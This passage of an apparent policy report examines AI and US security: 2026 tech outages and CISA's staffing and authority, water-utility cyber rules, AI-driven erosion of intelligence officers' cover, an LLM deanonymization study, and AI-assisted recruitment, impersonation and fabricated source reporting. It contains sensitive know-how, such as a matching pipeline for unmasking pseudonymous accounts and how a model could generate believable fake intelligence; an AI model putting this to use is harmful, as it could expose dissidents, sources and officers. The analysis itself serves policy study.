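| 17 | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and other services | Internal update |
| 17 | NSA | Classified internal network | Security patches for PHP |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that any of these outages was a cyberattack. Homeland Security and intelligence officials told a House committee the same, attributing the outages to maintenance and patching (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*). Statements made within days deserve some caution, because Polish investigators needed more than three months to work out how attackers got into one power plant. Still, most of the organisations named a specific fault, which is better evidence than a simple denial.

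Hackers attacked the CIA and, according to a person who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press, breached an unclassified system for analysing publicly available information. No one has linked the breach to the outages.

James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, overstated the evidence when he said many of the outages appeared to come from a rush to patch weaknesses that AI is uncovering. Only the NSA's outage seems to fit that description, and AI's role in it is a little uncertain. The Associated Press says AI helped to find the PHP flaws, but Matishak reported the day after the outage that the role of AI remained unknown. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI and did not say what the original network fix was for. Transport officials linked the FAA's failure to the replacement of old equipment.

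Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, took a different lesson from that week. Starks (2026), in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*, reports him saying that systems must withstand bad patches and failed upgrades as well as attacks, and that excitement over AI-discovered flaws may have drawn attention away from this. Some measures, such as pumps that staff can work by hand, help in all these cases. They keep water flowing whether a hacker or a contractor stopped the controller, so money spent on them is not wasted if the threat from AI turns out smaller than feared.

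### Who can give orders

CISA's October deadline applied only to federal civilian agencies. CISA cannot order a state government, a bank or a town to patch anything, and it has no authority over the military. When a reporter asked Andersen about the NSA's outage, he referred the question to the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of.

The government sets up a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to respond to a major cyberattack. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, leads assistance to victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence. The government formed such a group in December 2020, after discovering that Russian hackers had entered federal networks through SolarWinds software. CSIS describes the group as an informal forum that CISA coordinates without clear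 power to direct the other members.

Private infrastructure owners mostly do not have to cooperate with the federal government, though it has some emergency powers. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order power companies to protect or restore the grid. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can issue emergency orders when drinking water is in imminent danger and local authorities have not acted. These powers apply only when a crisis is under way or close, so they do not help during the months when a flaw goes unrepaired.

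In the CSIS article, Faulhaber proposes a physical operations centre for staff from CISA, the Energy Department, the FBI, the military, the intelligence agencies and state and local governments. They would work under a lead agency, such as CISA, which would be given more authority. He argues that a large attack could disrupt the networks officials need to coordinate the response. That is a good reason to put them in the same building. But the attack may also cut off the utilities, so the centre would need radios or satellite phones to reach them.

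The July water attacks give some idea of what such a centre could add. It could not have improved on Braham's 90-minute recovery, but the crew there recognised the attack only when they heard about other towns. If the first towns had reported to it on the first day, the centre could have warned utilities in other states, some of which reported incidents later that week.

The evidence for strengthening authority is weaker. Faulhaber says that recent, smaller attacks showed the need for better coordination and leadership, but he doesn't name the attacks, so readers can't judge whether a stronger leader would have helped. Clearer command could settle disputes between federal agencies, such as over which victim gets the few available specialists first. But it would not require a town to disconnect a controller unless Congress also changed the law for local and private owners.

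A centre also needs staff, and CISA is already short of them. Keeping one desk occupied around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and staff take leave, so thirty desks would need about 150.

### CISA's staff and budget

Walkinshaw says CISA now has about 2,200 employees, down from almost 3,400 before the Trump administration's cuts (Newsroom America, *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages*, 2026). That is a fall of about 35 percent. In August The Record put the loss slightly lower, at nearly 1,000 employees. At a Senate hearing on 19 November, Senator Elissa Slotkin said the agency's budget had been cut by $385 million (Gooding, *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears*, 2026).

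The administration gave political and practical reasons for cutting CISA. *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported that the White House resented what it saw as the agency's part in suppressing conservative views through its work on election misinformation. In its May 2025 budget request, the White House said that CISA had cared more about censorship than about critical systems, and that the cuts would remove duplicate offices and return the agency to its core work. In an executive order that March, the administration had argued that states and towns should take more responsibility for their own preparedness.

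Ending the misinformation work can't account for the loss of a third of CISA's staff, because it was a small part of what the agency did. Many people took buyouts or resigned, so who left depended on who wanted to go as well as on which jobs the agency could spare.

The administration has since partly reversed itself. In June 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Congress that CISA needed 2,800 people and promised to refill about 600 jobs. He said the agency was "about half-staffed" (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*), but by his own figures it had nearly four-fifths of the people it needed. Even so, an official target 600 above the current level is better evidence that the cuts went too far than anything the critics have said. The target is still 600 below the old level, so the administration continues to hold that the agency had been too big.

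The agency is rehiring slowly. In September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances, and they would bring its staff to only about 2,450. The president's budget proposal for 2027 would eliminate nearly 900 more positions and cut over $700 million, about a quarter of what the agency received in 2024. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, report that this could mean 900 more layoffs. If some of those positions are already vacant, there would be fewer layoffs, but the cut would interfere with the rehiring plan.

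CISA has had no confirmed director since January 2025. The president's nominee, Michael LoSapio, is a former security chief at the software company Palantir. At the November hearing, he declined to say whether he supported the cuts, because he did not yet work at CISA.

It is harder to establish whether the cuts have done harm. Mullin told the House in November that CISA had "not missed a mission", but he could not say how many employees it had. *America Exposed* (2025), by Issue One, a political reform group, says the cuts leave local operators to "fight nation-state actors on municipal budgets" and virtually guarantee that adversaries will succeed. The report cites attacks on pipelines, hospitals and courts, but adversaries were attacking those before 2025 too. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that industry leaders and local officials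 have told a senator of "reduced responsiveness and support". This is more direct evidence of harm, but it includes no figures.

The PHP episode gives some support to Mullin's claim. CISA issued its advice on the day of the fix and its order to agencies within a day of the first working attacks. But a few skilled people can write an alert for the whole country, while helping towns of 4,000 people takes staff in every region. Andersen named regional field workers among his hiring priorities, which suggests that they are part of the shortage.

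House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the effects. In August the office had not yet decided whether to do so. A month later, the Democrats introduced a bill that would make CISA assess its own workforce (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). The most useful measure for either review would be how long utilities that ask for help wait now, compared with 2024.

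### Sharing warnings and reporting attacks

Because AI agents attack many organisations at once, a warning from the first victim could protect the rest. If one utility reports the internet address an attacker is using, others can block it. But the hacking group Storm-0940 gained lasting access to some organisations within three hours, so a weekly bulletin would be too slow.

Many of these warnings pass through information sharing and analysis centres, which collect them for a particular industry or group. The centre for state and local governments was free to members for years because CISA helped to pay for it. CISA cut about $10 million of the centre's funding in March 2025 and ended the arrangement that September. The centre now charges its members, including towns that already struggle to hear about flaws in time. CISA's own automated feed of warnings remains free, but CSIS cites a Congressional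 Research Service finding that participation in such programmes, and their value, have varied.

Companies also worry about being sued for sharing information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects those that share technical details of attacks in good faith and exempts them from some antitrust and disclosure rules, but sharing is voluntary. Issue One urged Congress to renew the law before it expired on 30 September 2025. Congress let it lapse, then revived it in November, but only until 30 January 2026. Short renewals weaken the law even while it is in force, because a company's lawyers cannot base a permanent sharing arrangement on protection that may end in ten weeks.

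A separate law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, will require organisations to tell CISA about a serious attack within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final one and set a new target of May 2026, more than four years after Congress passed the law.

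The draft would leave out many of the places that were attacked in July because it covers water systems only if they serve more than 3,300 people. Braham, with 1,700, would not have to report. Sparing small towns the paperwork is reasonable, but attackers who look for default passwords often find them there. A 72-hour deadline is also too long to warn other utilities in time, since the July attacks reached at least seven states in about four days.

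### Rules for water utilities

Federal law requires little of water utilities on cybersecurity. Since 2018, systems serving more than 3,300 people have had to assess their risks (including those to their computers), write an emergency plan, and confirm to the EPA every five years that they have done so. They do not have to send the EPA the assessment or meet any cybersecurity standard. In May 2024 the EPA said that over 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of this law, and that some had never changed default passwords.

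In March 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water industry associations joined them. They argued that the agency had imposed a new requirement without following the proper procedure, and that small systems could not afford it. A federal court suspended the policy in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

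The high-voltage electricity grid has binding security standards, which an industry body called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes and federal regulators approve. Regulators can fine companies that break them. The patching standard requires grid operators to review new security fixes at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install each relevant fix or write a plan for reducing the risk in some other way. A company can therefore take 70 days and still comply, which is ten days longer than the imaginary town took. Taking that long to fix the PHP flaws would have meant 66 days of exposure.

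Copying the electricity rules would therefore not solve the patching problem for water, and two operators who have to wait for a contractor could not realistically meet a shorter deadline. The American Water Works Association, one of the groups that fought the EPA's 2023 policy, supports a similar industry-led body for water. That body could start with rules that do not depend on a contractor or a quiet night, such as banning default passwords and controllers that anyone can reach from the internet.

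## How AI makes covert identities harder to keep

An intelligence officer cannot change a face or fingerprints the way a utility can change a stolen password, and many governments have collected both at their borders since the 2000s. Records made for ordinary purposes, such as checking passports or billing hotel guests, can therefore expose an officer years later if a security service finds and combines the right ones. This used to take so much labour that most records were harmless. The argument that AI threatens American spying is mostly that it reduces this labour.

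### Cover as agreement between records

A false identity is a set of claims that other people can check. A CIA officer might pose as Peter Lang, a 41-year-old sales manager from Ohio who has visited the region twice before. In 1980 a suspicious policeman could inspect Lang's papers, which the CIA had made, and telephone his employer, where someone would vouch for him. Today the policeman can also look for Lang in records the CIA does not control, such as university photographs, old hotel bookings and the online profiles of his supposed colleagues.

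A cover identity holds as long as its records agree. Each record has to fit all the others, so possible contradictions grow faster than the number of records. Five records make 10 pairs to compare, and 20 make 190. A single mismatch rarely proves anything, because honest people's records contain contradictions too. Clerks misspell names, and people leave failed businesses off their CVs.

American agencies call this mass of data, and the analysis of it, ubiquitous technical surveillance (UTS). The FBI defines the purpose of UTS as "connecting people to things, events, or locations", according to the Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025). The FBI distinguishes five kinds of data: visual observations by cameras or people, signals from devices such as phones, financial transactions, travel records, and online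 traces such as advertising data. Much of this data is collected for ordinary business reasons rather than for surveillance, such as the records hotels keep for billing.

The audit cites a 2015 finding by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that four card payments could single out 90 percent of the cardholders in an anonymised dataset. Singling out a cardholder means that only one customer in the data made those four payments. To identify that customer, someone still has to link them to a record with a name on it.

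### Why one officer can no longer be two people

CIA officers once kept several identities for use in the same country. An officer could cross the border on one passport and take a hotel room under another name, because nobody would compare the two. Biometric border systems make such comparisons automatically. If a man enters as Peter Lang, but the airport recorded his fingerprints in 2019 under the name Martin Hale, the system can show both names. According to former officials, the CIA responded by limiting officers to one alias per country.

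That rule works only if each government searches just its own records. SCSP, the policy group that wants AI to assist case officers, calls the rule "dangerously obsolete". Facial recognition can compare a photograph with pictures online, so a classmate's holiday album from 2009 can connect an alias to a true name in any country. Governments also share border data with their allies and steal it from one another.

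An identity can also fail because it has too few records. Emily Harding argues in CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World* that false identities seem "paper thin" without decades of social media behind them. She cites an example from The Economist in which an immigration officer asks a traveller to describe the route to their childhood school and checks the answer on Google Maps.

Cameras made covert officers' movements as hard to hide as their names. In 2010 a team killed a senior member of Hamas in Dubai. Within a month, the Emirati authorities had identified the team's members from camera footage, travel records and phone records, and attributed the killing to Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. The team's passports mostly carried other people's names, so the investigation exposed faces and methods more than true identities. CSIS doesn't mention AI in its account of the investigation.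 By 2018, according to a senior CIA technology official, surveillance in about 30 countries was so thorough that local services no longer bothered to follow the agency's officers.

Modern facial recognition is a form of AI, and airports were using it well before chatbots existed, so AI has been damaging covert identities for about a decade. The newer worry is that AI can now interpret the rest of the data as well.

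### What AI adds to stored data

A city with 100,000 cameras would record 2.4 million hours of video a day, and watching all of it once would take 300,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Mulligan, the former case officer who expects human sources to become more valuable, thinks AI makes the difference here. Security services have long had too much data, nearly all of it about innocent people, and AI can search it quickly without anyone watching the video.

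AI can help expose covert identities by searching large collections of photos for a matching face. Facial recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures of the same person, and looks for close matches. Larger searches produce more false matches. If the software wrongly matches one stranger in a million (an invented figure), a search through 10 million faces returns about ten wrong people and perhaps the right one. Travel records might then show that only one of them was in the country on the day in question.

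Records about the same person are hard to combine because they describe that person differently. One may give a maiden name, and another only a job and a city. Older programs needed data in neat columns to compare records, but a language model can read a forum post or a letter and infer details about the writer.

Software can also flag unusual behaviour. Former American officials say that by the early 2000s Singapore had linked its flight, customs, hotel and taxi data, and that a visitor who took too long to get from the airport to a hotel would trigger an alert. That was a fixed rule, so someone had to anticipate the behaviour it would catch. A system that learns how ordinary visitors behave can flag unusual behaviour that nobody anticipated, though it will also flag many people who aren't spies.

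AI can do all this long after the event, whereas an officer whom nobody caught at the time used to be safe. CSIS describes how a service with one picture of a suspected officer meeting a source could trace where the officer had been over the previous ten years, and with whom, but it does not cite a case. The service would need ten years of usable images, and many camera systems overwrite their video within weeks. But a government might keep a list of who passed which camera, and when, for decades, because it takes up much less space than the video.

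It is harder to say which services already work this way. Mulligan describes systems that would notice when a passer-by seems to take something from an officer and then identify that person, as well as tiny drones that follow suspects around the clock. But he is writing about what the CIA should do, and says he makes few claims about current operations. Privacy International, a campaign group that investigated intelligence agencies' practices, concludes in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* that their AI can "likely" map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. The group says "likely" because the agencies disclose almost nothing. CSIS says China's Ministry of State Security has developed an AI system that can track American spies, but gives no figures for how well it works.

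### What exposed people in the recorded cases

No public account of a blown operation describes modern AI exposing it. The earliest of the best-known cases began in Milan in February 2003, when a CIA team abducted a Muslim cleric known as Abu Omar. Italian investigators, working without AI, later searched records that phone companies had kept and found a group of mobile phones that had been close to the scene and had called only each other. The phones led them to hotel bills and card payments, and the authorities charged 23 Americans.

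The case that comes closest to AI involves a network of CIA sources in an unnamed Middle Eastern country, in an undisclosed year before 2015. According to one anonymous intelligence source, the only source for the story, the CIA gave the network's members phones and told them to switch the phones on only when they had a message to send. The local security service exposed the network with an algorithm that looked for phones people hardly used. The precaution gave the members away because almost everybody else's phone was in constant use. The published account mentions an algorithm but not AI, and a simple program that counted calls could have done the job.

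In 2014 hackers working for the Chinese government began stealing files from the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees. The theft, discovered in 2015, covered nearly 22 million people and included fingerprints and background information for security clearances. A foreign service could use such files to find an embassy employee whose supposed diplomatic career looked wrong. News reports said the CIA withdrew officers from China as a result, which the director of national intelligence later denied. Around the same time, former officials say, Russia began quickly identifying new CIA officers at the Moscow embassy, probably from details such as pay and unusually fast promotion. The officials suspected that the stolen files had helped but did not know. The thieves used ordinary hacking, and no public account describes anyone applying AI to the files afterwards.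 Someone could do so later, because the fingerprints will still identify the same people in 2035.

The DOJ OIG audit describes a 2018 incident that occurred while the FBI was working on the case against the Mexican drug trafficker El Chapo. Someone connected to his cartel told an FBI agent that the cartel had hired a hacker, who had watched people going in and out of the American embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official as a person of interest. The hacker used the official's phone number to obtain a record of calls and the phone's location. According to the FBI, the hacker then used the city's cameras to follow the official and see whom the official met. The agent said the cartel used the information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential sources and witnesses.

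The audit does not mention AI in that case, and the hacker did not need to break anyone's cover, because the FBI official held an ordinary embassy post and the secret was the identity of the people the official met. The case does show that criminal groups, as well as states, can buy this kind of surveillance. In another example from the audit, the head of an organised crime family searched a suspected informant's call logs for numbers that might belong to law enforcement.

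U.S. adversaries have the same problem. After Russian agents poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020, the investigative group Bellingcat identified the men who had been following him by comparing leaked phone data and flight records with Navalny's own memory of his travels. One agent had switched on a phone near Navalny's hotel on the night of the poisoning. CSIS credits the identification to patient research by people and does not mention AI.

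### How the FBI responded

The same audit is the best public evidence on whether American agencies have reacted too slowly to UTS. In December 2022 the inspector general told the FBI's director that the bureau's response had been "disjointed and inconsistent". The director then put UTS in the bureau's highest risk category, and in January 2023 the FBI formed a team of senior officials to list its weaknesses and plan how to fix them.

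The auditors asked for the team's analysis and a year later received a single page with general questions, such as whether existing training was sufficient. The FBI's counterintelligence staff had already written a detailed study of how UTS could compromise a typical investigation, but the office that ran the team had not heard of it until the auditors asked. The plan was still a draft in November 2024, almost two years after the warning. By then every employee had to take a 45-minute awareness course, but the advanced courses remained optional and had few places.

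DOJ OIG made four recommendations, including one to put someone clearly in charge when UTS exposes an operation. The FBI neither accepted nor rejected them, but promised corrective action. It also said the single page was only an outline of its analysis. The audit mostly covers the period up to January 2024, so the FBI may have improved since. The audit also doesn't show that other agencies were equally slow. Officials at a partner agency told the auditors that their most senior executives had directed a coordinated response, though most of the details are redacted in the public version.

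### Matching two accounts to one person

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models can connect an anonymous account to a real person. They started with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so their real identities were known. The researchers then removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what each person had revealed in their posts.

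The AI system correctly named 226 of the 338 people (67 percent), named 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess for the rest. When it did give a name, it was right 90 percent of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers think a human investigator might need hours to do the same work.

A second experiment worked in the other direction, starting with 987 known people and searching for their accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A program summarised each account, shortlisted similar ones, had a language model compare them closely, and gave no answer if the model's confidence was too low. When the threshold was set so that 99 percent of its answers were right, it found 45.1 percent of the people. An older method, adapted from one that had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1 percent. Most of the improvement came from the close comparison,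 since the shortlist alone found only 4.4 percent.

The method also worked on larger pools of accounts. When set so that 90 percent of its matches were correct, the program found 68 percent of the people among 1,000 accounts and 55 percent among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues project about 45 percent for a million accounts, but they did not test a pool of that size.

People who reveal more are easier to identify. In a test on film discussions, the researchers split each person's posts into two halves and used a program to match them. It matched 3 percent of those who had mentioned only one film in both halves, and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. This is a problem for cover identities, because a convincing one needs a long online history, and everything the officer personally writes for it adds material that software might match to the officer's own life.

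The tests probably overstate the danger to a trained officer. People who publicly linked their accounts were not trying to hide, as the researchers acknowledge, and nobody tested the method on officers under cover. But the agent also tried to identify the scientists in 33 anonymised interviews, and the researchers judged 9 of its answers correct, though they could not fully verify them.

AI that can identify people behind pseudonyms may threaten potential sources more than intelligence officers. A defence ministry official who complains about his government under a pseudonym, for example, has usually had no training in hiding his identity. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use AI to unmask dissidents and journalists. They note that the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator, at much lower cost.

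### Fifty officers in a city of ten million

A very accurate detector can still be nearly useless if what it looks for is rare enough. In a hypothetical city of 10 million people, 50 are foreign intelligence officers. The security service has software that flags 90 percent of the officers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. The service also has a list of 2,000 suspects that includes 40 of the officers.

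| | Whole city | List of suspects |
|---|---|---|
| People searched | 10,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Officers among them | 50 | 40 |
| Officers flagged | 45 | 36 |
| Other people flagged | about 10,000 | about 2 |
| Chance that a flagged person is an officer | 0.45% | 95% |

Both columns use the same software. When it searches the whole city, it flags 45 officers along with 10,000 students, night-shift nurses and people having affairs. If a surveillance team needs a week to check each person, one team would need more than 190 years to check everyone flagged. When the software searches only the list, it flags 38 people, whom the same team could check in 38 weeks.

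Better software would help, but for half the alarms in the city to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 220,000.

Combining different kinds of data might achieve that. Suppose the service runs a second detector on travel records, as accurate as the first, and investigates only people whom both have flagged. If the two make mistakes independently, they leave about 40 officers and 10 other people. But independence is unlikely, because a foreign engineer who works irregular hours, for example, will look strange in both phone and travel data for the same innocent reason. If both detectors flag exactly the same innocent people, the second removes no false alarms. The real number of false alarms would be somewhere between 10 and 10,000, and no public research shows where.

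Lermen and colleagues also estimated that, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find, their method could identify about 9 percent of the people behind such accounts, with 90 percent of its answers correct. To be that accurate, the program could wrongly match only about one in a million of the accounts that have no match. The researchers tested 5,000 accounts without a match, too few to measure so low a rate. Their result shows that a cautious program can avoid most false matches, but not whether one could search a whole city.

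The arithmetic also fits the recorded cases, in which investigators seldom searched a whole population. In Dubai and Milan they started with the time and place of a crime. Bellingcat started with Navalny's itinerary, and the cartel's hacker started by watching the entrance of an embassy. The exception was the network with the rarely used phones, where the service searched everybody and succeeded because few innocent people used phones that way.

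### Mulligan's case for protecting cover

Mulligan similarly doubts that any surveillance system could distinguish the occasional paper cup an intelligence officer leaves for a source from all the others people drop in cities every day. A security service cannot investigate every piece of litter, but it can investigate everything that a known or suspected officer drops.

He concludes that services will catch sloppy work more often. Today, slightly unnatural movements or timing may cause no serious concern, but software can compare them with how people normally behave. In the example, carelessness makes an officer easier to detect without adding false alarms, because innocent people don't make the same mistake.

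Cover will also matter more. In the 1990s Harold Nicholson, who taught tradecraft at the CIA, sold the names of trainees to Russia. Mulligan calls the damage "manageable" and thinks a similar leak now could be catastrophic. A leak moves officers from the first column of the table to the second, where the detector works. Nicholson's leak told Russia whom to watch from then on. A service with years of stored camera and phone records could also look up where each person had already been, and might find their sources.

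He also expects a greater role for officers under non-official cover, who do not appear on any list of embassy staff. This part of his argument is weaker, because such an officer depends on a civilian identity with a long and consistent history, which CSIS thinks has become hard to fake. His litter example may not last either, since it depends on investigation being expensive, and he suggests in a footnote that a service could pay people nearby a small fee to go and look.

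### How far "untenably risky" goes

SCSP takes a darker view, saying that AI and UTS are making the classic methods of espionage "untenably risky" and, in some places, nearly impossible to carry out safely. CSIS calls traditional tradecraft "dangerously obsolete", and the DOJ OIG audit reports that some FBI and CIA officials have described UTS as an "existential" threat. None of these judgements is backed by a public count of exposed officers, which is to be expected because agencies hide their losses and security services hide their methods. The officials have presumably seen cases that the public has not. SCSP drew on workshops with former practitioners, but it also wants a large investment in AI for spying, which a crisis would help justify.

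The base-rate argument gives American officers less protection than it seems to, because the service can look only at foreigners instead of all ten million people in the city. Suppose the city has 20,000 foreign residents and the service suspects all of them. Even without a leak or stolen files, the same detector would flag 45 of the 50 officers and about 20 innocent people, so roughly two in three of the flagged people would be spies. An officer who can pass for a local is better hidden, and so is a source who is a local, at least until a flagged officer leads the service to the source.

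The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. SCSP limits its strongest claim to some operating environments. Mulligan agrees that AI will make officers' lives harder, and he notes that until now only the most capable adversaries could regularly mount effective surveillance of well-trained officers. Both would probably accept that an officer in Beijing faces something close to the conditions SCSP describes, while an officer in a poor country with few cameras does not. As surveillance gets cheaper, more cities will become like Beijing. How quickly that happens matters more to American intelligence than whether the old methods have stopped working in general.

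The CIA says publicly that it can adapt. In the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), John Ratcliffe said that more officers would have to become as comfortable with computer code as with handling sources. He did not suggest that the agency would stop meeting sources, but a director would be unlikely to announce that in a speech to technology companies.

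The pessimists and Mulligan agree that losing a list of names is now more dangerous. Protecting these lists depends more on network security than on tradecraft. Hackers, not a spy like Nicholson, stole the Office of Personnel Management's files, and the AI agents that make intrusions cheaper can also sort through stolen documents. Even perfectly trained officers could lose their cover through an unpatched server at another department or at a hotel chain that once copied their passports.

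## How AI changes the recruiting and trusting of human sources

Even when an intelligence officer's cover holds, the officer has to find someone with access to secrets, persuade that person to hand them over, and work out whether they are true. AI can help with all of this. It also helps foreign services do the same to Americans and helps people with no secrets pose as sources.

### From a name to a source

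Recruiting a source usually takes months. An officer finds someone with access to useful information, assesses what might motivate them (traditionally money, ideology, coercion or ego) and builds a relationship before asking for anything secret. Once the person agrees to cooperate, the officer has to arrange safe contact, decide what to ask for and keep checking the answers.

Finding potential sources used to depend heavily on whom an intelligence officer met at conferences and embassy receptions. *Geostrategically motivated co-option of social media*, a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, describes how LinkedIn made this long and meticulous work much easier. Language models make it easier still, because they can read a ministry's staff pages and years of forum posts and pick out employees who have access to sensitive information and sound unhappy.

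Using AI to search for potential recruits helps most against countries whose citizens write a lot about themselves, so the United States is an easy target. SCSP also expects rival services to run such searches on their own staff to find the people American software would choose. The services could then watch those people or use them as bait.

AI can also coach officers before they meet a source. Mulligan suggests that they give a secure model what they know about the source and ask which objections to expect, which topics to avoid and even how to dress. Good officers already work much of this out by intuition, so beginners would probably gain most. Mulligan notes that models already rival people at persuasion in narrow settings. But someone considering a crime that could get them killed is harder to persuade than the volunteers in a persuasion experiment.

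### Fake consultancies and the Americans they approach

On 10 June 2026 the FBI seized 13 websites of fake consulting firms. According to the Justice Department, the people behind them had been advertising jobs such as "International Affairs Consultant" since November 2023, aiming at Americans with current or past security clearances. They paid well for research reports, moved conversations to encrypted apps and then pressed for "insider" information. Contracts and confidentiality agreements made the firms look legitimate.

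The FBI blamed Chinese intelligence, while the operators denied that any foreign government was involved. Defense One's *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (2026) reports that prosecutors say the firms persuaded American officials to sell sensitive information. The department did not say in its announcement how many officials did so or whether any of the information was classified.

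The operators' known use of AI was modest. They generated photographs of staff, which, unlike stolen pictures, cannot be traced to a real person. Otherwise they were careless. *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China’s Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, notes that one firm's supposed employees had the names of characters in the comedy film *Anchorman*. The operators evidently needed to fool only a few applicants who wanted the money and did not look closely.

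Chinese intelligence was recruiting sources online before generative AI. A decade ago, a Singaporean named Dickson Yeo set up front companies on LinkedIn to recruit sources. In the 2022 fiscal year, American defence contractors with clearances filed more than 26,000 reports of suspicious contacts, some of them linked to social media, according to an article from Air University, the US Air Force's academic centre. Those reports predate the public release of ChatGPT, so a large number of approaches is not in itself evidence of AI use.

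The intelligence services of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned jointly in 2026 that Chinese targeting of personnel had increased. ABC News' *Five Eyes alliance warns that China is targeting personnel* reports that Chinese officers were posing as recruiters on LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork. The *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* from New Zealand's security service, NZSIS, explains how they first request a harmless article, then ask about military matters or government decisions. Writers have often shared something they should not have before they become suspicious. Semafor linked the warning to concern that Beijing was using AI to flood recruitment sites with deceptive offers. Beijing called the accusations "entirely fabricated".

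AI would mainly help here by letting one officer keep up many of these slow conversations at once. SCSP reports that China has leaned on AI partly because it has fewer officers with overseas experience than Russia, whose services have used the technology more cautiously. Closing websites does little to limit the number of approaches. FDD points out that after American authorities seized a Russian operation's fake news sites in 2024, the operators rebuilt them within 24 hours. FDD recommends warning former officials too, because they are less likely than serving ones to receive security briefings.

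### Calls from officials who never made them

In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Secretary of State Marco Rubio and used AI to imitate him. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* reports that the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two people. The State Department thought the aim was probably to gain access to information or accounts, but did not know who was responsible.

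The episode was part of a pattern dating to at least 2023, according to the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025). In the routine the FBI describes, the impostor sends a text or a message in a cloned voice, chats briefly about something the target knows well, and almost immediately suggests moving to an encrypted app. There the impostor may ask about trade or security policy, request an introduction to someone the target knows, or ask for a code that lets the impostor copy the target's contact list.

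A contact list is valuable to an intelligence service because it shows who knows whom. But the impostors also asked people to wire money abroad, which is ordinary fraud, and the FBI does not attribute the campaign to any government. Some of the callers may be criminals with no interest in policy.

Impersonation can also succeed without AI. The State Department cable about Rubio described a separate campaign, linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, against scholars, activists and former American diplomats. The hackers posed as an invented State Department official and invited people to a meeting. Anyone who followed their instructions would almost certainly have given them lasting access to a Gmail account. The hackers didn't need to clone a voice, because their targets had never heard the invented official speak.

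SC Media's *FBI warns of scammers impersonating agency online* (2026) describes criminals who used AI-generated videos of senior FBI officials to send fraud victims to fake complaint websites, which collected the victims' details. The FBI advises people who receive doubtful messages to find the supposed caller's number independently and call back, and suggests that families agree on a secret word.

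### Why inventing a source used to be hard

In 1941 Juan Pujol, a Spaniard living in Lisbon, convinced German military intelligence that he was spying for it in Britain, where he had never been. He made up his reports using a guidebook and a map. In one he wrote that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine, which a Scottish reader would have found odd. The Germans believed him anyway, and he later worked for the British, running a network of imaginary sources.

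Few people could do what Pujol did, because a fabricator has to know enough to be plausible, remember every earlier lie and answer unexpected questions. A language model supplies the knowledge and the memory, and could have prevented Pujol's mistake about what people drink in Glasgow. Mulligan describes how a source could give a model the names of colleagues, the structure of the office and his own past reports, and get back believable new reports. Running the model privately would hide this from the local security service. Adding notes on what the case officer usually asks would make the reports more convincing.

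Genuine sources may fabricate intelligence because they have lost access to secrets and fear losing their pay. Other people never had access but work in a ministry, have an impressive job title and want the money. Forging photographs and documents used to require the help of an intelligence service, which usually meant that the source was secretly working for the other side, but AI now lets anyone do it.

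AI weakens checks on whether a source's story is coherent and matches public facts. It gives a dishonest source much less help with questions whose answers the service already knows from another secret source. For example, an officer can ask what happened at a closed meeting that American intelligence has intercepted, and no public model will have that information.

An intelligence service can also test a source by checking their predictions. If a good guesser would be right half the time about events such as an unannounced visit, a fabricator has about a 3 percent chance of getting five in a row and a 0.1 percent chance of getting ten. The service has to wait for the events, so it may rely on a liar for months. These checks also fail, as they did long before AI, against a source whom a foreign security service controls, because that service can supply true but unimportant secrets to build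 trust.

### Can software spot a lying source?

Mulligan suggests also using AI to check sources. Small drones could confirm that sources work where they claim to and meet the people they mention. He also cites a 2025 laboratory study by Yuan and colleagues, whose model distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy. It used facial muscle movements, gaze, head position and "micro-expressions", involuntary movements almost too brief to see. He expects the model to be less accurate in the field.

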